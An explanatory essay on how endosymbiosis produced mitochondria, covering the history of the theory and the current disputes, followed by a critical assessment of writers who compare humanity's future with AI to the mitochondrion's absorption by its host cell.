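# Endosymbiosis, Mitochondria and the Idea That AI Would Absorb Humanity

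## What is endosymbiosis, and how do we know that it produced mitochondria?

Endosymbiosis is a relationship in which one organism, the endosymbiont, lives inside the cells or body of another, the host. It is common today. Bacteria live inside aphids, mealybugs, tube worms and many single-celled organisms. Much older cases of endosymbiosis produced mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, and chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. Both descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells, lost the ability to leave, and became permanent parts of their hosts.

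Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this history as a model for the human future. They suggest that a more capable system might absorb people instead of destroying them, much as one ancient cell absorbed another. This reasoning uses a set of past cases, called a reference class, to estimate what is likely to happen to an incumbent, the party already established when a new and possibly more capable one appears. Whether the mitochondrion is a good case to reason from depends on what happened to its ancestor, and biologists have established some parts of that history much more firmly than others.

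### Cells, genomes and organelles

A cell keeps its hereditary instructions in DNA, and the complete set is its genome. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually specifies a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's chemistry. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, are made partly of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Because every living cell has ribosomes, biologists could later use them to compare organisms as different as a wheat plant and a bacterium.

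Prokaryotes are typically single-celled organisms without a nucleus, the membrane-bound compartment that holds the chromosomes in other cells. Eukaryotes, which include all animals, plants and fungi and many single-celled species, have a nucleus. Biologists long treated the prokaryotes as one group, the bacteria. Then Woese and Fox (1977), in *Phylogenetic structure of the prokaryotic domain*, compared ribosomal RNA across species and found that certain methane-producing microbes belonged to a line of descent separate from all the typical bacteria, now called the archaea. The cell that took in the mitochondrion's ancestor was probably an archaeon or a close relative of the archaea.

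An organelle is a specialised part of a cell that cannot live on its own. Mitochondria are organelles that use oxygen to break down the products of food and use the energy to make ATP, a small molecule that the rest of the cell uses as fuel. They also assemble iron-sulphur clusters, which many enzymes need, and help make amino acids and fats. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) says that almost all eukaryotes have a mitochondrion or some altered version of one. *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite, has a remnant that makes no ATP but still assembles iron-sulphur clusters. Chloroplasts use the energy of sunlight to build sugar from carbon dioxide and water, and release oxygen. Plants have both organelles, while animals and fungi have only mitochondria.

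The line between an endosymbiont and an organelle is not sharp. One working test is whether the inner partner needs the host to make and send in proteins for purposes other than nutrition. Mitochondria depend on such proteins almost completely. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) places the original merger about two billion years ago and reports that in humans and yeast the nucleus holds the genes for about 99 per cent of mitochondrial proteins. The mitochondrion keeps the few genes that remain after a long process of loss and transfer to the nucleus.

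### The history of the theory

The Swiss botanist Simon Schwendener discovered that a lichen is a fungus living together with a photosynthetic partner, and in 1878 the German botanist Anton de Bary coined the word *Symbiose* for such arrangements. *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* (Martin, Garg and Zimorski, 2015) credits the Russian biologist Constantin Mereschkowsky with probably the first thoroughly argued case, made in 1905, that some cells arose when one kind of cell came to live in another. Mereschkowsky compared chloroplasts with cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, and correctly concluded that chloroplasts were reduced cyanobacteria that had entered a larger host. He also believed that the nucleus had begun as an endosymbiont, but this view has serious difficulties because the nucleus resembles no free-living cell in its membranes or its chemistry. He did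 not recognize that mitochondria also came from bacteria.

In the following decades, Paul Portier in France and Ivan Wallin in the United States argued, with little success, that mitochondria originated as symbiotic bacteria. Both thought that mitochondria could grow outside cells, but what Portier had seen was almost certainly contaminating bacteria. In 1925 the American cell biologist Edmund Wilson called Mereschkowsky's scheme an "entertaining fantasy". He supposed that many people would find Wallin's ideas "too fantastic for present mention in polite biological society", but allowed that they might some day deserve more serious consideration.

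Wilson's remark about polite society reappeared 42 years later in a footnote to the paper that revived the theory, Sagan (1967), *On the Origin of Mitosing Cells*. Lynn Sagan, later better known as Lynn Margulis, had reportedly had the paper rejected by fifteen journals. She conceded that the ideas were not new, but she combined them into a single account of how the eukaryotic cell arose, fitted that account to the biochemistry of the 1960s, and pointed out that molecular methods could test much of it. In her scenario, photosynthetic microbes had begun to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which every other cell then had to tolerate or avoid. A cell that could not use oxygen swallowed a bacterium that could, the two became unable to live apart, and the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. Some of the resulting cells later took in swimming bacteria, which she proposed became the flagellum,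 the whip-like structure that propels many eukaryotic cells. Some of their descendants then acquired photosynthetic bacteria, which became chloroplasts.

Biologists argued through the 1970s and into the 1980s about whether endosymbiosis had produced organelles. According to Gray's *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* (2017), the dispute centred on the mitochondrion. Many biologists held that organelles had formed from within the cell. Rudolf Raff and Henry Mahler proposed that a large oxygen-using cell had folded its membrane inwards to gain working surface, and that pockets of the membrane had pinched off as mitochondria. Lawrence Bogorad suggested that the genome of a single ancestral cell had split into clusters of genes and that a membrane had formed around each, producing the nucleus, the mitochondria and the chloroplasts. A 1974 attack on the endosymbiotic theory had the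 subtitle "a revival of Special Creation?", after the doctrine that God made each kind of organism separately.

### The evidence for a bacterial origin

Mitochondria and chloroplasts resemble bacteria in several ways, some of which are stronger evidence of endosymbiosis than others. Both organelles have at least two membranes, which is among the weaker evidence. A cell that engulfs another wraps it in a pocket of its own outer membrane, so an engulfed cell that already had a membrane would end up with more than one. But Raff and Mahler could also explain a second membrane, by supposing that the pinched-off pocket acquired it later. The folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane, where it makes ATP, are stronger evidence. Some alphaproteobacteria, members of a large and varied group of bacteria, have similar internal folds, and a related protein organises the junctions of the folds in both.

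A better clue is that cells do not build mitochondria or chloroplasts from scratch. New ones form when existing ones grow and divide, much as bacteria do, so each organelle has its own line of descent within the cell. The botanist Andreas Schimper had argued for this view of chloroplasts in the nineteenth century, and Mereschkowsky relied on it, because a part that the cell made itself would have no such lineage. Division does not prove endosymbiosis, however, because a piece of the cell's own membrane might have come to multiply this way. The organelles' independence is also limited, since genes in the nucleus now control most of the machinery for division.

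Mitochondria and chloroplasts also have their own genomes, typically circular like those of most bacteria. Anyone who thinks mitochondria began as pockets of membrane has to explain how DNA got into them. Bogorad's gene-cluster hypothesis offered an explanation, so the presence of DNA alone could not settle the argument. The DNA was valuable mainly because biologists could compare it, letter by letter, with the DNA of other organisms.

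An organelle needs ribosomes to make proteins from its own genes, and those in mitochondria and chloroplasts are of the bacterial type. Martin and colleagues point out that the ribosomes in the surrounding cell are of the archaeal type, so a plant cell has three separate sets. Making proteins doesn't seem to require three sets, but descent from three different ancestors explains them.

Ribosomal RNA also provided the decisive test. After two lineages separate, each accumulates its own changes in the genes they both inherited, so the number of differences between two versions of a gene roughly indicates how long ago the lineages separated. If chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria, their ribosomal RNA should resemble that of free-living cyanobacteria far more than the version encoded in the nucleus of the same cell. The nuclear version should be the closest match if chloroplasts instead formed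 inside the cell.

The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle, who worked at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia, described this test to Gitschier (2015) in *The Philosophical Approach*. Linda Bonen, a former technician of Woese's, had moved to Nova Scotia and knew the method his laboratory had developed. The researcher fed a culture radioactive phosphorus, extracted the RNA, cut it into short pieces with an enzyme and listed the sequences of the pieces, which took about three months for a single organism. The more sequences two lists had in common, the closer the kinship. Doolittle and Bonen tried this on the chloroplasts of an alga, *Porphyridium*, and the result favoured kinship with cyanobacteria. Bonen then joined Michael Gray, also at Dalhousie, and they did the same with mitochondria from wheat embryos. That RNA was also of the prokaryotic kind.

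Mitochondria were harder to place precisely because their genomes differ so much between species. The team that published the human mitochondrial genome in 1981 found endosymbiosis an attractive hypothesis but doubted that the endosymbiont had been any closer to living prokaryotes than to eukaryotes. Yang, Oyaizu and colleagues (1985), in *Mitochondrial origins*, sequenced ribosomal RNA from two more bacteria, each from a different subdivision of what biologists then called the purple bacteria. They concluded that the mitochondrion's ancestor belonged to the alpha subdivision, now called the alphaproteobacteria. This group also includes the rickettsias, which live as parasites inside eukaryotic cells, and several bacteria that associate closely with plants. Three years later, Gray (1988), in *Organelle origins and ribosomal RNA*, wrote of a "general acceptance" that mitochondria and chloroplasts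 both came from bacteria, although he still found the case for mitochondria more awkward. That case became clearer when biologists sequenced the mitochondrial DNA of the jakobids, a group of single-celled eukaryotes, and found that it looks like a shrunken bacterial genome. The richest mitochondrial genomes found so far contain 66 protein-coding genes, while a bacterium typically has thousands.

Margulis proposed a bacterial origin for the flagellum in the same paper as her successful proposals about mitochondria and chloroplasts, and she defended the idea for the rest of her life. Researchers looked for a genome in the flagellum too, but found none. Without one there was no sequence to compare, and the proposal has gained no support.

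### What biologists still dispute

The bacterial ancestry of mitochondria is no longer in serious doubt. A 2025 preprint, *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, calls it "indisputable". Most biologists also agree that all mitochondria share a single origin and that chloroplasts, with very few possible exceptions, share a later one. Most of the proteins in a modern mitochondrion do not appear to come from alphaproteobacteria, which is why Gray's 2017 retrospective describes both organelles as mosaics. Biologists also do not know which bacterial branch the ancestor of mitochondria came from. Early analyses put it near the rickettsias, while some recent ones place it beside the alphaproteobacteria as a whole.

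The host is harder to identify. In most current accounts, it was an archaeon related to the Asgard archaea, whose genomes include genes for many proteins previously found only in eukaryotes. But archaea and bacteria build their membranes from different kinds of lipid, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind, so an archaeal host must at some point have replaced its membrane lipids. Some biologists prefer an account in which a bacterium first engulfed an archaeon and the mitochondrion's ancestor arrived later.

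Researchers also disagree about whether the mitochondrion came before the cell's nucleus and other internal structures or after the host had developed many of them. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used gene duplications to date these events and firmly concluded that the mitochondrion came late. *Eukaryogenesis*, a reply from February 2026, argues that so much rests on one type of analysis that it is premature to rule out an early mitochondrion. No known living species preserves an intermediate stage that could settle the question.

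How the partners first came together is the least certain part, and biologists have proposed more than twenty scenarios. Margulis thought that the swallowed bacterium helped its host to survive oxygen. William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998 that oxygen had nothing to do with it. In their hydrogen hypothesis, the archaeal host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste, and the two drew closer until the host enclosed the bacterium. Because mitochondria appear to be related to rickettsias, others have suggested that the bacterium began as a parasite that drew ATP from its host. It is also unclear how the bacterium got in. Engulfing other cells is typical of eukaryotes and very rare among prokaryotes, so if the host was a simple prokaryote, the bacterium may have had to bore its way in. The predatory bacterium *Bdellovibrio* does this to its prey, but it kills the cells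 it enters. Mitochondria and nearly all their hosts can no longer live without each other, but *Endosymbiosis* cautions that this is no evidence that both sides gained at the beginning.

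## Who compares people with mitochondria, and what do they claim?

In 1981 the astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote that people are "the reproductive organs of the computer". Computers depend on people to build more computers. Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, quotes the remark in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He finds it not quite right, because he thinks people and machines depend on each other. Building a sophisticated machine also takes other machines, and today's cities could not support their populations without tractors, trucks and irrigation pumps.

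Jastrow's image leaves out the mitochondrion's loss of independence. Writers who compare people with mitochondria discuss that loss, or the merger that led to it, and draw quite different lessons.

### Skills that move into the machine

The microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski compared people with mitochondria in *Mitochondrial Singularity*, a 2013 essay on the blog Ultraphyte. Slonczewski defines the singularity as the day when machine intelligence overtakes the human mind, and asks whether it might already be under way in a form that people do not recognise: "Suppose we're becoming the mitochondria of our machines."

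The argument rests on how mitochondria lost their genes. Slonczewski starts from a bacterium with about 4,000 genes and notes that the human mitochondrion has 37. The essay counts about 1,500 genes in the nucleus as former mitochondrial genes, which is probably too many, because mitochondrial proteins have mixed origins. Occasionally a cell duplicates a mitochondrial gene and the duplicate ends up in the nucleus, so the cell has two working copies. Errors build up faster in the mitochondrial copy, which can decay without harm because the nuclear copy does the same job.

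Slonczewski sees the same sequence in technology. People invented writing, then printing, then computers to store what they had once memorised, and their unaided memory faded once the external copy was good enough. Slonczewski says most people can no longer remember a seven-digit number long enough to dial it. The essay also describes computers that win at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and robot seals that keep hospital patients company. Each time a machine takes over a task, people decide that the task was never really human. Slonczewski doubts that skills can be separated so cleanly, since memory feeds imagination: "Once we can no longer remember, how shall we imagine?"

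One weakness of the comparison is that when a mitochondrion loses a gene, all its descendants inherit the loss. Most of Slonczewski's examples are changes of habit, which a later generation could reverse if it had a reason to. For example, a child can memorize a telephone number even if their parents never did.

Slonczewski presents this as a supposition and is unsure whether to welcome it. The mitochondrion is "a ghost of its former identity", but cells with mitochondria made complex multicellular life possible, and machines with people inside them might create something even more remarkable. The essay ends with the question of what essential contribution would remain human, and gives two examples from fiction. In Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, a human being is the mind of a spaceship. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people as a source of energy. People are part of a larger machine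 in both, but only McCaffrey's human steers it. A mitochondrion is more like the people in *The Matrix*. One reader replied that people would still admire and judge whatever the machines produced.

### Mergers as the engine of evolution

Blaise Agüera y Arcas founded Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research group, which studies the foundations of computing and artificial life. He set out a much broader theory in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and in a talk of the same name at the Long Now Foundation in September 2025. He focuses more on what the merger produced than on what the mitochondrion lost.

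Agüera y Arcas starts from an argument by the mathematician John von Neumann. Around 1950, von Neumann reasoned that anything able to reproduce must contain instructions for building itself, a mechanism that carries out the instructions and another that copies them. Biologists later identified these as DNA, the ribosome and the enzyme that copies DNA. Agüera y Arcas concludes that every living thing is a computer. In his view, when two organisms merge, two computers begin to work in parallel and can together compute more than either could alone. The merger also adds information, because partners that reproduce together need instructions for fitting together that neither needed before. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he considers Darwin's theory only half of the explanation for evolution. According to Reboil's transcript of the talk, he holds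 that mutation and selection adapt an organism to its surroundings without making it more complex on average, and that mergers give evolution its direction.

Lynn Margulis held much the same view, and Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that few biologists accepted it. She was right about mitochondria, but that does not settle whether she was right about this. In Edge's collection of comments on Margulis, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne credits her with a correct idea that changed biology, but says being right about organelles led her to think she was right about everything else.

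Agüera y Arcas adds AI to the eight major transitions in evolution that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed in 1995, which include the origins of eukaryotes, multicellular organisms, insect colonies and human language. He takes three typical features of these transitions from their work: things that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as a whole, the parts divide the labour, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. In *Evolutionary Transition*, the tenth chapter of his book, he also adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, followed by AI, which he describes as a partnership between human and electronic entities that already existed.

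After the talk, Benjamin Bratton, who directs the Antikythera research programme, asked Agüera y Arcas whether AI would count as a ninth stage, and he said yes. In their published conversation, *What Is Intelligence?*, his criterion was how big a deal it is on a planetary scale. This is much looser than the biologists' three features, since an asteroid impact can matter on a planetary scale without anything having merged.

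He also believes that mergers happen constantly and that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry picked out only the largest. His smaller examples include termites, which can eat wood because organisms in their gut digest it, and stretches of viral DNA that have become part of the human genome. Counting these makes mergers look common, but a termite's gut microbes, a virus in a chromosome and a mitochondrion have very different relationships with their hosts. Including more kinds of partnership makes the count less useful for judging how often one organism absorbs another as completely as happened with mitochondria.

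It is also unclear which partner people are supposed to resemble. In *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas compares mitochondria to heat engines. Coal-burning engines gave human societies a huge new supply of energy, as mitochondria did for cells, so people take the place of the host. In Slonczewski's version, people are the mitochondria. Agüera y Arcas does, however, describe city dwellers as parts of a larger whole, so specialised that they could no more survive alone than a single body cell could. He warns that this dependence is a weakness, since a nuclear weapon detonated high above a country could destroy its electronics and cause mass death.

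He thinks asking who is in charge is mostly a mistake. Wheat has shaped farmers' lives at least as much as farmers have shaped wheat, though people assume that the farmer dominates. He argues that dominance hierarchies let aggressive animals of one species avoid constant fighting, and in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, he denied that there is any real top or bottom among species. He makes a partial exception for AI because a language model learns to imitate human behaviour, including jealousy and the urge to control, so it is not absurd to ask whether it might become our boss. Even so, he ranks AI well below nuclear war and climate change as a threat to human existence.

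Agüera y Arcas finds reassurance about the human future in the survival of older forms of life. Bratton raised the idea that people have had their time and something else will now take over. Agüera y Arcas disagreed: "There are still bacteria after there are eukaryotes." Bacteria even gained places to live, he said, because animal guts were new environments for them. He acknowledged that "there are aggressive symbioses, there are die-offs", and also collapses, and said he did not want to minimise them. He still sees a general pattern in which living things become more composite and more complex.

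This reassurance has little to do with the mitochondrion. Nearly all bacteria alive today descend from bacteria that never became organelles. Their survival suggests that a species may carry on outside a merger, but the mitochondrion's lineage carried on inside one, so the example offers little comfort to someone who expects people to be absorbed.

### The program soup

Agüera y Arcas supports his theory with a computer experiment that had a forerunner in the early years of electronic computing. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), Nils Barricelli published studies between 1954 and 1963 in which patterns of numbers copied themselves, mutated and entered into symbiosis. These interactions produced larger self-reproducing structures, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms.

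In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with a "soup" of 131,072 short programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They did not design any of the programs to copy itself. A byte can take 256 values, and in the simple language they used, only ten of these are instructions, such as "add one", "move a pointer" or "copy this byte over there". Most of the others do nothing. The computer picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program, split it in the middle and put both halves back. Because instructions and data shared the same string, a running program could rewrite itself or its partner. Nobody scored the programs or rewarded any behaviour.

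In the smaller version that Agüera y Arcas showed in his talk, a joined pair at first carried out only about two operations on average. After some six million pairings, the average rose abruptly to several thousand, and about 5,000 of the 8,192 programs in the soup were copies of the same one. In their essay *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika compare the change to water freezing or boiling. It happens because a program that happens to copy itself onto its partner leaves two copies, each of which can do the same in its next pairing.

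The team tried to establish where the first copiers came from. With a low rate of random mutation, copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, so that no new randomness entered, they took over in about half. The copiers had not simply been present in the original random mixture either. In runs of only 128 rounds, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000, against 22 per cent of the time when the team planted one working copier at the start. The team concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. No copiers emerged in another programming language, which had a single instruction and whose shortest known copier was 60 bytes long.

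Agüera y Arcas interprets the results as evidence for mergers. He tracked short strings within the programs and found that fragments of about a byte were being copied almost from the start, and that fragments joined into longer ones, which joined in turn. He calls this an upside-down tree of life, in which branches come together instead of splitting.

Two years later, work by his own group undercut part of that support. The 2024 team could recognise a copier only after it had taken over the soup. Working in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that tests a single program by running it against random partners through five generations. In the ordinary soup, they had to test about 5 million programs on average before finding the first copier. Drawing completely random programs took more, about 29 million. But when they drew random programs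 in which half the bytes were instructions, they needed only about 450,000, without any interaction in a soup.

Knierim and colleagues also blocked mergers, which they defined as the copying of neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. When they limited how far mergers could build on earlier mergers, copiers still emerged but no longer took over the soup. They still think that real organisms gain a great deal by exchanging genes, but they do not consider the pairing of programs an effective model of that exchange. In this system, merging helps copiers spread, but the claim that it creates them is now much weaker.

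The experiment is even less useful for judging what would happen to a weaker party. The number of programs never changes, so each new copy erases what was there before. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write the reaction as a copier plus "food" yielding two copiers. They also gave each of the roughly 8 million bytes in one soup its own label and tracked the labels. Without a takeover, about 3 million different labels remained. When a copier took over, the number fell suddenly and a few labels dominated the soup. Some fragments survived inside the copier, but most of the original material left no descendants.

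This is not evidence that the weak perish, because the soup has a fixed size and copying therefore always destroys something. The experiment also contains nothing like the meeting in question, between an established organism with its own way of making a living and a more capable one. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), researchers added a useful task, and programs evolved the ability to copy themselves together with the ability to solve mathematical problems. That is a better model of how abilities arise, but it does not show what would happen to an absorbed partner.

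### Merging on purpose

Others recommend a merger. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that it had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He argued that people were improving the algorithms and being changed by them. He thought superhuman AI was certain to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first.

Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" because he thought that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He thought it better to form a single team whose members care about one another. The other possibility he saw was that people would serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is not needed after that.

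Altman and Agüera y Arcas both favour merging, but for contradictory reasons. Altman fears a struggle for dominance between species, which Agüera y Arcas considers a false picture of how species relate. Altman's merger is also far vaguer than the one that produced mitochondria. He wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, though friendship does not turn two organisms into one. In June 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with his 2017 essay.

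Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has a more definite proposal. People take in information quickly but put it out slowly, by talking or typing. Musk argues that an implant could speed up their output enough for them to keep up with AI and share in what it does. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a commentator who cites Altman likewise hopes for an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to help people keep their grasp on the world. In all these plans people would choose the merger and try to set its terms, which the ancestor of the mitochondrion could not do.

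The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have also suggested that people and AI might one day form a single "evolutionary individual". *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, likens this to the fusion that produced complex cells.

### The merger model as an argument

None of these writers sets out the whole inference from mitochondria to people. Put together from their separate claims, the merger model, which holds that an incumbent's likely fate is absorption into a larger whole, runs as follows:

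1. A more capable cell absorbed an incumbent, the mitochondrion's ancestor, and did not destroy it.
2. Mergers of this kind are common enough that we should expect one when an incumbent meets a more capable party.
3. People stand in the same relation to AI as the mitochondrion's ancestor did to the cell that absorbed it.
4. For the incumbent, absorption is better than destruction.

The first three premises imply that AI will probably absorb people. The fourth makes that good news, at least by comparison. Slonczewski relies on the first and supposes the third, but leaves the fourth open by asking what would remain human. Agüera y Arcas argues chiefly for the second. Altman holds something like the fourth and does not need the other three, because he recommends a course of action without relying on the biological precedent. Refuting the merger model would therefore not refute his proposal,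 and a successful brain implant would not show that the model was right.

A list of mergers, however long, is not enough to support the second premise, because it doesn't show how often similar meetings ended with one side dead or driven out. Any estimate of what people should expect would have to count those meetings too.

The third premise is that AI corresponds to the host cell and people to the bacterium it took in. The forecast changes if the host was not the more capable of the two, or if people are more like the host than the bacterium.

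Whether the fourth is true depends on what "better" measures. A lineage can multiply enormously inside a larger system without its members living well. In a passage about farming, Agüera y Arcas himself says that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners because there are so many of them.

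## How did a free-living bacterium become a mitochondrion, and what did it lose?

The merger model assumes that a more capable cell absorbed the mitochondrion's ancestor without destroying it. Absorption took many steps, probably over a very long time, and Michael Gray tried to reconstruct them by comparing modern organelles with their closest bacterial relatives. According to *From Ancient Philosophy to Endosymbiotic Theory*, he proposed that the bacterium lost its cell wall, acquired transporters (proteins that carry molecules across a membrane) and shed many of its genes. Some of those genes moved to the host's nucleus, and the host then made their proteins and sent them to the organelle. Biologists understand this movement of genes and proteins fairly well because it still happens in living cells, but they know much less about how the two partners met.

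### The two partners

In 2015, biologists discovered the Asgard archaea, the host's probable relatives, from DNA in deep-sea sediment (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026, *Asgard archaea*). Laboratories have grown only a few strains. Two of them have long, often branching arms supported by an internal skeleton of the protein actin. According to *Peculiar morphology of Asgard archaeal cells close to the prokaryote-eukaryote boundary*, researchers saw no eukaryote-like compartments inside.

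Two large studies from 2026 tried to work out which genes came from which partner. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* took protein families widespread among eukaryotes and searched for their closest relatives in 47,545 prokaryotic genomes. For each family, the study built trees that placed each candidate group next to the eukaryotes in turn, and weighted each tree by how well it fitted the sequences. Across the 4,290 best-resolved families, Asgard archaea received half of the total weight. Alphaproteobacteria were a clear source mainly for proteins that work inside the mitochondrion, in respiration, iron-sulphur cluster assembly and the mitochondrion's own protein-making machinery. About a third of the families had their closest relatives in neither group.

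Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, reconstructed the proteins of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes and found a different balance. About 4 per cent came from alphaproteobacteria, about 3 per cent from Asgard archaea, and about 4 and 2 per cent from two other groups of bacteria, the Myxococcota and the Planctomycetota. The shares are small partly because the team discarded doubtful assignments and partly because a third of the ancestor's protein families have no detectable relatives outside the eukaryotes. Neither reason explains why the host's lineage contributed far more than the bacterium's in one study and about the same in the other. Bernabeu and colleagues suspect that such differences come mostly from how complete the genome databases are. In both studies, the bacterium that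 became the mitochondrion supplied only a small part of the eukaryotic cell's genes.

Researchers also disagree about how the host lived. *Inference and reconstruction of the heimdallarchaeial ancestry of eukaryotes* (2023) placed eukaryotes inside one Asgard class, the Heimdallarchaeia. *Deep origin of eukaryotes outside Heimdallarchaeia within Asgardarchaeota* (2025) added 223 new genomes and concluded that eukaryotes had branched off before that class diversified. It traced the earlier result to some genomes that mixed sequences from two groups of archaea. It also inferred that the common ancestor of Asgard archaea and eukaryotes lived without oxygen and depended on hydrogen.

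In February 2026 a team led from the University of Texas at Austin reported evidence for the opposite view. It had assembled 404 Asgard genomes from marine sediments, 136 of them from Heimdallarchaeia, and, according to UT Austin's *New study published in Nature on an expansion of genomic catalog*, found genes for using oxygen and coping with its toxic by-products. Brett Baker, who led the work, said in UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life* that our own ancestor probably had these abilities too. This would help explain how an archaeon could have lived near a bacterium that needed oxygen. The result may be compatible with the 2025 study, which describes an ancestor older than the host, because the host's lineage could have adapted to oxygen in between. However, *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their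 close association* attributes at least some of the resemblance between eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia to genes that the two lineages exchanged as neighbours.

The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria is hard to place on the evolutionary tree because mitochondrial genes have changed quickly. Fast-changing lineages accumulate chance similarities, so tree-building methods tend to group them together even when they are not close relatives, and the rickettsias also change quickly. According to *On the origin of mitochondria*, attempts to correct for this have produced conflicting answers, with some placing mitochondria next to the rickettsias and others next to free-living alphaproteobacteria. If the ancestor was a close relative of the rickettsias, it may already have been adapted to life inside other cells.

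It is more certain that all mitochondria come from the same event. In 2023 two researchers proposed that the Metamonada, a group of single-celled eukaryotes that includes *Giardia*, got their shrunken organelles from a different, earlier bacterium. If so, their genomes should contain hardly any genes from alphaproteobacteria. Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*. Only 5 of 930 ancestral protein families that the group shares with other eukaryotes had a clear alphaproteobacterial origin, but 14 of 87 proteins of the shrunken organelles did. Most of those 14 do jobs that mitochondria do in other eukaryotes, such as importing and folding proteins and building iron-sulphur clusters. The oxymonads, a branch of the Metamonada that has lost the organelle, had none.

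### How they met

Much evidence from living organisms supports Lynn Margulis's scenario, in which one cell swallowed another. Most known endosymbionts of single-celled hosts entered by being eaten, and so did the ancestors of all chloroplasts. Kay and colleagues concluded that the host had internal membranes and a skeleton able to draw material into the cell before the mitochondrion arrived, but nobody has yet seen a living Asgard archaeon engulf anything. A cell that swallows bacteria also normally digests them. *Eukaryogenesis* argues that accidental capture doesn't explain the hard step from predator to cooperating partner, because the two cells would have had no earlier exchange to build on. One proposed answer is that the host stored captured bacteria and ate some of them when food ran short.

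Other biologists think the bacterium forced its way in as a parasite, as rickettsias do today. A parasite can spread without benefiting its host, so this account needs no cooperation at the start. The difficulty is explaining how a harmful infection became useful, though this can happen. In the 1960s Kwang Jeon noticed that bacteria had infected his laboratory amoebae and were killing many of them, and within several years the surviving strain could not live without the bacteria. But those amoebae were already complex eukaryotic cells, and the host of the mitochondrion may not have been.

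Martin and Müller's hydrogen hypothesis begins with an exchange of waste products instead. Müller had helped discover the hydrogenosome, an organelle that makes ATP without oxygen and gives off hydrogen. Hydrogenosomes descend from the same endosymbiont as mitochondria, so that ancestor may have been able to live with or without oxygen. In the hypothesis, the bacterium fed on organic matter and gave off hydrogen and carbon dioxide, both of which the host needed. Where there was no other source of hydrogen, the host could survive only beside the bacterium, and natural selection favoured hosts with more surface touching it. As the host surrounded the bacterium, it began to cut off the bacterium's food.

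The hypothesis resolves this problem with gene transfer. Genes for taking up and breaking down sugars moved from the bacterium to the host's chromosomes. The host could then import food for the bacterium and extract some energy from it on the way, so the host no longer needed hydrogen. On this account, the host depended on the bacterium at first, rather than being a strong cell that captured a weak one.

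The hypothesis also explains why the two cells did not compete. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* argues that a host living on organic matter would have had no need for a bacterium that competed for the same food. The first two Asgard archaea grown in the laboratory do live on organic matter, namely amino acids, but the host may have lived differently from its modern relatives. *Lokiarchaeon is hydrogen dependent* (Sousa, Neukirchen and colleagues, 2016) reports signs of hydrogen dependence in an Asgard genome, as the hypothesis predicts. The 2025 placement of eukaryotes outside the Heimdallarchaeia also favours the hypothesis.

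The evidence from mitochondria for the hydrogen hypothesis is mixed. Chen and colleagues concluded that mitochondria in the last common ancestor of eukaryotes already had enzymes for making hydrogen, alongside the machinery for using oxygen. Bernabeu and colleagues did not recover those enzymes in their reconstruction and inferred an ancestor that lived with oxygen. Chen and colleagues are unsure whether the enzymes came with the bacterium, since only 3 of the 137 alphaproteobacterial genomes they examined had nearly the full set. They also date the mitochondrion's arrival to after the nucleus and most other internal structures, which conflicts with the hydrogen hypothesis because it requires a simple host.

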